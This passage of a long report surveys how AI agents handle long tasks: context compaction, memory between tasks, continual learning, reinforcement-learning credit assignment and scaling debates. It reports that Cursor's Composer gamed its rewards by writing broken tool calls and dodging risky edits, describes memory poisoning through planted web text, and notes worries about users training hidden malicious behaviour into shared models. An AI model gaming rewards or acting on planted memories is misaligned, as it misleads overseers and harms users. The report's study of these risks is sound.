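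To test the method, Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 do all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, one after another in a single session. The session processed more than 80 million tokens and cost about $55. The agent averaged 68.25% over five such runs, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. On three other sets of tasks, scores under the two arrangements differed by at most 3 points.

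This shows that an agent can work through a very long session without leftovers from old tasks getting in its way, but not that it can do one task with 89 dependent parts. The Terminal-Bench tasks are unrelated, so the agent doesn't need to remember one to do the next, and agents that started each task in a fresh session scored just as well. In a single large task, forgetting an earlier part could make a later one impossible.

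The scoring also hides the difference. An average of 68.25% means the agent completed about 61 of the 89 tasks, and each failure lowered its score by only one task. If all 89 parts had to succeed and the agent had a 68.25% chance at each, it would almost never finish. It would need to get each part right 99.2% of the time to have an even chance of finishing. On ChainSWE's chains of bugs, agents did far worse when each fix had to build on their own earlier changes.

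Semenov and Dorofeev also tried series of three or four related tasks on three real software projects. Their method and ordinary compaction both completed the series on the two simpler projects. On the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the compaction summary left out details of the first task that the agent needed for the second, so it had to explore the code again. Their method kept those details, and it cost 23% less across the three projects. But on the last kernel task the agent got stuck in a loop and needed human help. They ran each method only once per project, so the results only illustrate how the methods can differ.

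### Trained context management and longer windows

Developers have also begun to train models to manage their own context. Salle and colleagues cite Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, to summarise its own work during reinforcement learning. *CompactionRL* (2026) rewards both the agent's actions and its summaries according to whether the task succeeds, so the model learns to write summaries that help it finish. This improved results on two coding benchmarks without enlarging the context. The gains didn't consistently carry over to work in a single window without compaction, which suggests much of the improvement came from better summaries.

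In another method, Context-Folding, the model learns to open a separate context for a subtask and return only a short message to the main one. Semenov and Dorofeev report that this keeps the main context near 8,000 tokens while the agent processes more than 100,000. Rewarding success alone didn't teach the model to use separate contexts well, so the developers also penalized it, for example, for filling more than half of the main context without opening a separate one.

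Newer models have improved in several ways at once, so it is hard to say whether longer windows or better selection has done more for long tasks. GPT-5.4 handled frequent compaction better than GPT-5.3-Codex, but it is newer and also has a larger window. Salle and colleagues couldn't tell whether it wrote better summaries or had more training in continuing from them.

With a longer context window, an agent can take more steps before it loses any information. At 2,000 tokens per step, a million-token window holds 500 steps and a 128,000-token window holds 64. But on tasks that leave most of the work in files, extra room soon stops helping. Semenov and Dorofeev found no gain in accuracy above 120,000 tokens. At about 50,000 tokens, the agent was just as accurate but took up to twice as long because it had to explore the same code again.

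On the same kind of task, clever selection hasn't raised success rates much either. None of the alternatives Salle and colleagues tested beat an ordinary summary. The clearest gains from selection are lower costs and, above all, better preservation of rules. Copying a few dozen tokens back into the context preserved rules better than any summary did. Most of these studies use tasks with a fixed goal, so they don't test how well either approach works when a client changes the instructions in the third month and the agent has to remember which earlier promises still apply.

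## Learning on the job over weeks and months

Someone who takes over a company's accounts is usually slow for the first few weeks. Six months later, they make fewer mistakes, notice when a bill looks wrong and know which director will answer a question the same day. An agent with fixed weights can write down which director replies quickly, but it starts each task with the abilities it had on its first day, plus whatever it can read.

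*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, puts both kinds of change into one formula. An agent has weights θ and stored information *s*, such as notes. Experience *e* changes one or both through an update procedure *U*:

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

An agent that only takes notes changes *s* but not θ. Continual learning means lasting improvement through changes to either, without losing useful old abilities. A test of learning has to measure later work as well as recall, because an agent might recall every bill it has processed and still miss the next duplicate.

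### Memory carried between tasks

The notes and retrieval that help an agent within one task can also carry facts to later tasks, if the harness keeps what the agent saved and uses it at the start of each new task. *Agent memory*, a guide from the industry foundation AAIF, describes several products that do this. Claude Code reads standing instructions that people write and keeps its own notes on corrections and preferences. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and stores them for one user or a whole organisation.

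Deciding what to save is hard. If a user picks Python for one prototype, an agent might wrongly record that as a permanent preference. Saved facts also go out of date, often without any message that contradicts them. For example, an agent might have a note to ask Priya to approve large payments, then receive an email inviting staff to her leaving party. AAIF cites STALE, a test with 400 scenarios of this kind. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right. Models sometimes recognised that a fact was out of date but acted on it anyway. Trusting the newest entry doesn't solve the problem, because a recent guess shouldn't override an older decision that a manager approved.

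Attackers can also plant false memories by putting text in a web page or document that gets an agent to save an invented fact. That fact then affects the agent's work long after the page has left the context. AAIF describes one set of experiments in which agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were also easier to attack. Recording where each memory came from helps, as does keeping people's instructions separate from the agent's own notes.

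### Libraries of saved procedures

An agent can also save methods. After a task, it reviews the feedback and writes or edits a "skill", a document that sets out the steps for a type of work. The harness makes the skill available for later tasks.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields, arranged roughly from easy to hard so that the same skills would be useful repeatedly. Some agents started every task afresh, while others worked through the tasks in order and maintained a library of skills. In law, finance and healthcare, a third group kept the record of earlier tasks and feedback but wrote no skills. In those three fields, the published scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 average 0.465 out of 1 when starting afresh, 0.568 with a skill library and 0.569 with only the record and feedback.

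Experience clearly helped the agents, but turning it into written procedures, called skills, brought no further improvement on average. Skills helped with tasks that needed a precise output or a repeatable method, while the plain record of experience was often better for open-ended tasks. The older model GPT-4o wrote more skills than the stronger models and reused them less.

The gains may also overstate what an office agent would learn. GPT-5.3-Codex improved most in healthcare, where its accuracy on questions with one exact answer rose from 32% to 86%. Some of that gain could come from learning which answer format the scoring program accepts. The agents also received feedback after every task, whereas the invoice clerk's manager may need a month to notice a problem.

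### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing the weights could give an agent new abilities, but the model uses the same weights for everything else it does. Research in 1989 showed that training a neural network on a new task could overwrite what it had already learned, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting.

Training on a new task can make even a model with two weights fail an old one. Suppose the output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights are 1. The model correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. A new task requires the answer 3 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. Training on the new task changes only *w*₁, because *w*₂ has no effect on this answer, and stops when *w*₁ reaches 3. On the old task, the model now answers 3 + 1 = 4. The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would have solved them, but the new training did not include the old example.

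Developers can avoid this by mixing old examples into the new training, which researchers call replay. If they can't keep the old data, they can penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or freeze the main weights and train a small set of new ones. A stronger penalty protects more of the old knowledge but makes the model less able to learn new tasks.

These methods can work well on narrow problems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at older ones still in production. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data) and a separate model for each configuration. But these models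 only predicted maintenance needs, which made forgetting easy to measure. An update to a language model could damage any of thousands of abilities, and no developer can test them all.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons and the neocortex changes more slowly. The article goes too far when it says catastrophic forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks of the 1980s, since at least one company has updated a language model several times a day while customers were using it.

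### Retraining on users' feedback

The company is Cursor, and the model is Composer. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each round of updates takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights.
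4. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if its scores haven't fallen significantly.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. One version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent it 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model wrote an invalid tool call, so Composer began writing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both faults in the reward.

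Composer learns from mistakes, but only those that users notice soon. Most of its feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, too soon to reveal many poor decisions about a program's structure. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, though each piece should be more informative because users will be judging finished work.

All users also share the same updated model. This model can get better at the edits programmers generally like without learning who must approve a release at a particular firm. Cursor was only exploring versions for individual organisations when it published this account.

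The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, asks how a developer would stop some users from training hidden malicious behaviour into a model that everyone uses. He also points out that safety tests before release mean less if the weights change every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

### Changing weights during a task

Test-time training updates a model while it works. The model predicts each piece of text before reading it, and the error provides a training signal without any human feedback. For a piece of text *x*ₜ, the update is:

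*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(*W*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

Here *W* is the set of weights that can change, usually a small part of the model, and ℓ measures the prediction error. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way, with step size η. Some architectures build this update into the network. They store earlier text as changes to *W* instead of keeping every token available, so reading the next token takes the same amount of computation however long the text gets. However, exact details can be lost, as they are in a summary.

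Many test-time training systems discard their changes to the model when the text ends. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that test-time training contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes for later work. Keeping them brings back the risk that the model forgets what it learned earlier. Predicting text well is also different from doing a job well. For example, a model that trains on a ledger with the wrong opening stock figure learns to predict that wrong figure.

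In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) note that studies of these methods usually measure prediction error, recall of inserted facts, or accuracy on a new task with a prepared training set. These results don't show whether an agent would get better at a job by doing it.

### The cost of separate weights for each customer

A firm that wants an agent to learn its habits may need its own version of the model's weights, which is expensive to run. A chip has to load the weights from memory to produce each token, but one load can serve thousands of requests at once. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 requests share the same weights. A single user with a private version might need over 100 times as much computing power per token. A large company could generate enough requests to run its own version efficiently,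 but a shop with five employees could not.

Storing only a small correction to shared weights would reduce this cost. A full update to an 8,000 by 8,000 table of weights contains 64 million numbers. A low-rank adapter replaces it with the product of two thin tables, such as 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000, which together contain 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Patel's estimate applies if a company's knowledge needs a full update. If an adapter can store months of experience at the company, small customers could afford it too.

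Private weights would also make it harder to change providers. Patel compares switching to dismissing an employee who has months of experience and training a replacement from scratch. Plain-text notes are much easier to move to another provider.

### Do agents improve over a series of related tasks?

Asawa and colleagues tested this with sequences of related problems that shared a pattern agents could discover only by working on them. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher score for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

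The same agent also does every problem with no memory of the others. If *r*₁ is its average score with experience, *r*₀ its average without it and *r*ₘₐₓ the maximum, the gain from experience is:

gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points available. This measure separates learning from the model's initial ability and from differences in difficulty between problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain across six kinds of task, 25.4%, with its full record in the context. With a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record and 7.8% with a notepad, but with Mem0, another memory system, it gained 20.2%, about the same as with the full record.

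Agents often held on to early wrong beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. On a set of epidemiology problems, no system learned much, apparently because chance correlations misled them. The sequences contained only tens of problems, which favours keeping the whole record. After months of work, an agent would have to leave much more out.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for machine-learning research. Agents worked on series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and code between problems, while the other started each problem from scratch. The table shows the advantage of keeping them, in points on a 100-point scale. Search efficiency is higher when an agent finds good solutions earlier.

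| Agent's model | Search efficiency | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

After a quarter of the time, the experienced agents led by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2. Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3. Once Qin and colleagues subtracted the effects of this head start and the quality of the first solution, no agent had an advantage from experience. Experience had given the agents reusable code and a good starting point, but it hadn't made them better at improving a solution. Most agents had only one run of each version, so small differences could be due to chance.

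In another test, every agent started afresh with only the "insight cards" it had written about earlier experiments. Relevant cards gave three of the four models tested a better first solution than cards from an unrelated series. But they lowered the same three models' search efficiency and did little to improve final results. Some lessons were too specific, such as one that kept Sonnet working with a weaker type of forecasting model.

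*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. Experts wrote 120 series of five assignments, with each series set in one job. In one series, an engineer lists the bug fixes available for a chip, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, repair the design, approve its security and warn customers. Agents keep their notes throughout the exam but must pass each assignment to reach the next. With one chance to revise each failed submission, Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.67% of the assignments and finishing 28 of the 120 series.

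Across 17 combinations of model and harness, the median pass rate was 62.5% on the first assignment, but only 8.3% of series were completed successfully. This drop doesn't by itself show a failure to learn, because an agent with an unchanging 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would complete 9.5% of series. Later assignments also have more requirements, which could hide some learning. The exam's developers acknowledge that measuring the contribution of experience would require a matching run in which agents lose their notes before each series. The harness made a large difference, with agents using the same six models passing 28.2% of assignments in one harness and 16.8% in another.

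### The dispute over continual learning

In a June 2025 essay, Patel (2025) argued that large companies were holding back from language models because it was hard to get human-like labour out of them, not because of old-fashioned management. A major reason for this difficulty, Patel argued, was that the models didn't improve with practice. Patel's later essay compares note-taking agents to a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each plays once, writes notes for the next and leaves. However good the notes become, no student will play well at the first attempt, because the skill has to build up in somebody's brain.

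Patel adds in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that some work can't be practised before a model is released. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but not of a court case, an election or a new business. If the useful information appears only during real work, models need to learn from small amounts of it. Patel also thinks that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise, and that keeping an ever-growing record in the context would be too expensive.

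Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the opposing case in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He argued that models already learn far more in training than any person knows, and that they also learn from examples in their context. He called this learning in context a little weaker and shorter-term than a person's, but estimated that a million tokens could hold days or weeks of human reading. Broad training and longer contexts might therefore be enough for most jobs. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem, and thought Anthropic also had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

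Amodei and Patel tested the argument on software. Amodei said that users of coding agents rarely complain about the agent's lack of experience at their company. Patel replied that code is unusual because the project serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support, since it meant that a model could read the project and learn what a new employee would need months to learn. The two then discussed Patel's video editors, who spend months learning what the audience likes. Amodei thought a sufficiently capable AI could learn this from past interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, and by asking the staff questions.

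In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi offers a simpler version of the same answer. Patel had complained that a model learns his writing style after four corrected paragraphs but loses it when the session ends. Zvi suggests saving a set of good examples and including them in every session.

Frequent model releases may reduce the need for agents to learn on the job. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a customer who always uses the newest model will see them roughly triple in six months without any such learning. Long contexts could then supply the local knowledge. If a job produces 30,000 tokens a day worth keeping, six months (about 125 working days) takes 3.75 million tokens. That is nearly four times a million-token window, but not impossibly large. Rereading it all at Claude Fable 5.2's cached price would cost 75 cents per step, or $750 for a day of 1,000 steps, so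 the agent would still need to be selective about what it rereads.

The saxophone comparison is strongest for skills that nobody can write down and that a model hasn't already learned. The students in the comparison start with no musical ability, whereas a model using a new accounting program has already learned from descriptions of many others and may need only a page on the differences. The experiments support Amodei in that models do learn from a record of earlier work, but they also support Patel, because even the best agent on Asawa and colleagues' tests achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

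### Comparing month six with month one

To separate the two positions, a firm could keep one model for six months and compare its work in the first and last months. The tasks might have become easier in the meantime, so several versions of the agent should do the same new tasks in month six:

| Version | What it has from the earlier months |
|---|---|
| Fresh | Nothing |
| Notes | Everything the working agent wrote down |
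| Long context | As much of the full record as fits |
| Retrained | The notes, plus weights trained on the record |

The difference in performance between the fresh version and each of the others shows the value of that form of experience. Repeating the test every month would show whether this value keeps growing or levels off once the agent knows where to find things. The firm should also compare an employee who has done the job for six months with an equally skilled newcomer who has read the same notes.

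If Amodei is right, the versions with notes or a long context should keep improving and gain about as much as the experienced employee. If Patel is right, those versions should level off early while the employee, and perhaps the retrained version, keep improving. The result could differ between jobs. For example, notes might be enough for bookkeeping but not for editing videos. A firm that upgraded its model in month four would learn much less, because it couldn't tell the benefits of experience from those of a better model.

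## Training models on tasks that take a long time

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to prepare a model for long tasks before releasing it. They have the model practise tasks and adjust its weights after each attempt. This works best when attempts are short and a program can score them. Month-long tasks are slow to attempt and hard to score, so developers train on shorter tasks and rely on the ability carrying over to longer ones.

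### One reward for a whole episode

An agent's policy π_θ gives each possible action a probability, based on the context *h*ₜ that the model has in view at step *t*. If *J*(θ) is the average reward per episode, the usual training methods move the weights θ in this direction:

∇*J*(θ) = average over episodes of Σₜ *A*ₜ ∇ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Researchers call this the policy gradient. The term ∇ log π_θ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the action *a*ₜ more likely. The advantage *A*ₜ estimates how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

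The simplest methods give every action in an episode the same advantage, which is the episode's reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice, so its average reward is 0.25. Every action in the two successful attempts gets an advantage of +0.75, even the useless ones, while every action in the six failed attempts gets −0.25, even the good ones. GRPO, a popular method, does roughly this and then rescales the advantages.

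This works because useful actions appear more often in successful runs, so over enough episodes training raises their probability more than it lowers it. But long episodes make the process slow. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that agents' episodes routinely run to 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, compared with about 30,000 for a hard competition maths problem. One set of coding runs averaged 64 turns. If a wrong command at turn 3 causes a run to fail, the dozens of sensible commands after it get the same penalty. Working out which command caused the failure is called credit assignment.

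Measuring the effect of a single action takes many more episodes when the task is longer. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it takes about 200 episodes with the action and 200 without it for the measured difference to be twice its standard error. In a task with ten times as many actions, the same action might raise the chance only from 50% to 51%. Measuring this smaller effect equally well would take about 20,000 episodes of each kind.

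Agents also succeed less often on longer tasks. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no successes. Every attempt in those groups has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

### Discounting and critics

Researchers can reduce the noise by giving actions less credit the further they are from the reward. They multiply the credit by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step between the action and the reward. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so researchers treat that many steps as the training horizon.

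| Discount factor γ | Horizon | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 90% |

An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would need a γ of about 0.999997 for a one-year horizon. A lower value makes learning steadier but teaches the agent to ignore distant consequences. In the accounts example, copying the wrong stock figure would then barely reduce the agent's discounted reward.

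*CompactionRL* sets γ to 1, which removes this discount, and adds a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from the agent's current context. If the predicted chance of success falls from 70% to 30% after the agent deletes a file, the deletion gets an advantage of about −0.4 before the run ends. However, the critic must learn from the same sparse final rewards. *GraphHCA* (2026) adds that training a critic as large as a language model is expensive.

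### Waiting for results

Long episodes also limit how often the model can learn from its results. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, trained a small agent with 150 updates to its weights. If each update had to wait for a new episode to finish, the same number would take:

| Length of an episode | Episodes in a year, one after another | Time for 150 updates | Episodes in a year with 1,000 parallel copies |
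|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8,760 | 6 days | 8.76 million |
| One month | 12 | 12.5 years | 12,000 |
| One year | 1 | 150 years | 1,000 |

Running many copies of a model in parallel solves the shortage of data, and a thousand year-long episodes might contain plenty of useful lessons. But the copies would all start with the same weights, and they could all make the same mistake in February because nobody would know it was a mistake until December.

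Developers can stagger the runs by starting a batch of month-long episodes every day, so that results arrive daily after the first month. But those results show how the model behaved 30 updates earlier, and it may no longer make those choices. The problem would be worse with year-long episodes, since the best models' time horizons now grow about tenfold in a year.

The delay depends on how long the agent runs, so a task that takes a person a month may be practical for training if an agent can finish it in a day. But an agent can't speed up a customer's decision or a long experiment. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to reproduce machine-learning papers. Reproducing a paper can take more than 12 hours because the agent has to run the paper's experiments. They considered reinforcement learning on complete runs infeasible.

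Liu and colleagues also needed a way to score the agent's work. PaperBench, their target benchmark, uses detailed marking schemes written by each paper's original authors. For training, they had an agent write the schemes and an open language model do the marking. This setup gave GPT-5 a score of 61, compared with 52 from the official judge with the human-written schemes. Both setups ranked the three models tested in the same order, but the agent might still learn to exploit the more lenient scoring by writing code that looks complete but doesn't reproduce the result. PaperBench's own judge is a different model, so the gains on that test are unlikely to come only from exploiting the training judge.

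### Finding out which steps mattered

Rewarding individual steps would reduce the noise and the delay. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment on maths problems in which supervising each step of the reasoning worked much better than supervising only the final answer. The experiment required 800,000 human labels, too many to collect for every kind of office work.

A model can do the labelling more cheaply. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a model review its own finished episodes and estimate the value of each step. Compared with GRPO, this raised success by 7.7% on simulated shopping and 13.8% on simulated household chores. *GraphHCA* avoids the extra review by comparing how often runs succeed from the situations before and after a step. If 20% succeed from the earlier situation and 60% from the later one, the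 step tripled the chance of success.

These finer comparisons rest on fewer examples, so they are noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes credit for the step with credit for the whole episode, in proportions that vary from step to step. Its method had the highest average success rates of those compared on the same two tests. The tasks in both tests take dozens of steps at most, so the results are weak evidence about work that takes thousands.

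Step scores can also reinforce mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that step scorers without an outside check tend to reward steps that look plausible over steps that are correct. Even an accurate check can reward a mistake. For example, a reward for matching the totals in the old and new accounts would have encouraged the agent to copy the wrong stock figure.

A more direct way to find out whether a step helped is to go back and try something else. Trainers save the state of a project at turn 40, have the agent continue from there several times with action *a* and several times with action *a*′, and compare the average rewards:

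effect of choosing *a* = average reward after *a* − average reward after *a*′

Zhang proves that this comparison is unbiased if every run starts from the same restored state and continues under the same conditions, but it can still be noisy. If 12 of 20 runs succeed after one action and 7 of 20 after the other, the estimated effect is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15. Repeating this comparison at each of 100 steps would take 4,000 runs.

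Restoring the state means restoring files, databases and anything else that affects the result, not just giving the model the same text again. Zhang also proves that a written record alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose an agent phones some customers and emails others for reasons missing from the record, and all of them pay. If the agent had emailed the customers it phoned, they might still have paid, or they might have refused. Trainers can restore a software project to an earlier state and try again, but they can't do this with real customers.

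### Training across compactions

When a run outgrows the context window, a summary written early in the run can determine whether the agent succeeds hours later. *CompactionRL* measured the effect of summaries on one agent by changing only the model that wrote them. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, ranged from 49% to 55.5%.

Compaction also complicates credit assignment, because it splits the run into separate pieces of text. If the trainer puts the final reward at the end of every piece, actions in the first piece seem to come just before the success and get too much credit. CompactionRL reduces their credit according to how much the agent wrote afterwards. With this training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 6.6 percentage points more of the bugs than the original model did with compaction. Any further training on coding tasks would probably have produced some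 of that gain.

Jiang and colleagues isolate the effect better because they compare their method with reinforcement learning that also uses compaction but rewards only success. Their method adds a reward for summaries that leave the agent's later behaviour unchanged. They measure this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each word of its next actions when it has the summary and when it has the full record, and they treat closer probabilities as a sign of a better summary. The added reward raised scores by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on a set of research questions.

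A summary that preserves the agent's behaviour can also preserve mistakes the agent makes with the full record. The comparison covers only the actions up to the next compaction, so a summary could drop the owner's promise about instalments without lowering its score if the customer's name didn't come up until after that compaction.

### Curricula, imitation and simulation

A curriculum starts with easier practice and makes it harder as the model improves. Liu and colleagues limited each training run to two hours, then four, then six. Over the three stages, the agent's PaperBench score rose from 55.9 to 57.3, then 58.7, then 62.6. Each stage also added more training, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the longer limits.

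Short time limits can also teach an agent the wrong strategy. Careful preparation that helps in the tenth hour earns no reward in a two-hour run, so the agent may learn to collect easy points first. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) proposes a "reverse-to-forward" curriculum. In a reverse curriculum, the agent starts near the end of a task, where the reward comes quickly, and later starts further back. Training still includes the task's real ending, but someone has to supply realistic half-finished work to start from.

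Imitation produced a larger gain than the curriculum. Before any reinforcement learning on the papers, Liu and colleagues trained their model to copy thousands of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trained model's score rose from 38.6 to 55.9, and its average run grew from 115 turns over 1.5 hours to 733 turns over 8.9 hours. Copying gives the model a target for every word, so it doesn't have to discover a successful 700-turn run by chance.

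Models could be trained to imitate records of human projects. These records could cover months or years of work, but they leave out most of the thinking and many abandoned attempts. A model trained to copy a project manager's emails might learn to write reassuring updates without learning to recognise a late project. The records would also contain few of the situations that the model's own mistakes create, so it might not learn how to recover from those mistakes.

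A simulated business could provide those situations and shorten the wait for results. If a simulated year takes ten hours to run, 876 of them can run one after another in a calendar year. In one such simulation, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Vending-Bench is designed to test agents, and developers have published little about training agents in simulated organisations, so it is unknown how much such training would help them in real ones.

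The main risk of training an agent in a simulation is that it learns the simulation's quirks. If simulated suppliers always offer a discount after the third request, the agent will learn to ask three times. A simulation also contains only the long-term consequences that its designers thought of. If they didn't think of a supplier that bills under two names, the agent won't encounter one in training, however many simulated years it practises.

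### From hours to weeks

Developers can't collect enough week-long episodes to train on, so they need the skills an agent learns on hours-long tasks to carry over to projects that take weeks. Some skills should carry over, because testing work before building on it, keeping notes and dropping an approach that has failed are useful in a project of any length. If a long project consists mainly of familiar pieces, an agent that gets better at those pieces will also finish longer projects without having practised any.

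Results on real work fit this expectation for tasks of up to about a day. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. That is higher than the March agents' 23% success rate on tasks half as long. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from transfer, because OpenAI may also have trained the newer models on longer tasks.

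In the KLong experiment, reinforcement learning used runs of at most six hours, yet it improved the agent's scores on a test where its runs had already averaged almost nine hours. The same training helped much less on other kinds of work. The agent fixed 314 of 500 software bugs instead of 304, completed 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks instead of 7, and solved 23 of 300 security tasks instead of 15. Each of these differences could be due to chance.

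The opposing view is that a model needs relevant examples of whatever it has to do. Growing time horizons would then mean that training has covered more of the parts of software projects, and practice with code would do little for negotiating or managing staff. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) partly supports this view. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 8,000 coding tasks gave poor results on other long-context tasks and sometimes made models worse. Replacing 1,000 of the coding tasks with pairs of contrasting agent records improved every result, so the choice of examples also affects how well training transfers.

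Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but one that may not extend to work that is hard to verify. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to such work because it may take months to find out whether a research direction is good.

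A task can take a long time because it has many parts or because its consequences arrive late, and week-long tasks probably fall between these two cases. When a task has many parts, practice on the parts should help a great deal, as it has in software. When the consequences arrive late, short training episodes contain no examples of what the agent has to learn. The model may still have read about it, since books and company reports describe many decisions that went wrong years later. It is uncertain whether reading is enough, and testing this would require tasks with real delays, not just larger programs to write.

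### Whether the gains must slow

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) makes the most detailed case for a slowdown once reinforcement learning becomes a large part of companies' spending. Using OpenAI's charts for its o1 and o3 models, Ord estimated that raising a maths score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computing power if the increase is in the computing power used to answer, or 10,000 times as much if it is in the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

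Such increases were affordable only because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as the initial training on text, making it ten times larger raises the total cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close, and expected perhaps one or two more jumps in ability before growth stopped being cheap.

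Earlier evidence also suggested that reinforcement learning gave limited returns. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

A year after Ord's essay, the slowdown he predicted hasn't appeared on METR's checkable tasks. This doesn't refute his cost calculation, because he allowed for some further growth and companies don't publish how much they spend on reinforcement learning. A small gain in reliability per step can also greatly lengthen the task an agent can finish, so a maths score doesn't translate directly into a time horizon. But Ord's prediction assumed that progress would depend mostly on more computing power for training, and other sources of progress seem to have become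 more important.

In support of this, METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up, mostly because of AI's help with research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after allowing for extra computing power, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli models the rate of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both doubles it.

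If Tadepalli is right, the cost of the experiments behind a model may have replaced the cost of training it, which Ord described, as the limit on progress. Progress could then continue as long as companies can keep expanding their research computing, and slow when they can't. On real work, growth may already be slower than the benchmarks suggest. Naam points out that between June and October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

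## Dividing, checking and resuming long work

A better harness can also let the same model complete longer work. It can give each agent a piece small enough to finish, and check that piece before other agents build on it. It can save progress, so that a crash in the third week doesn't force the project to start over.

### A long run from start to finish

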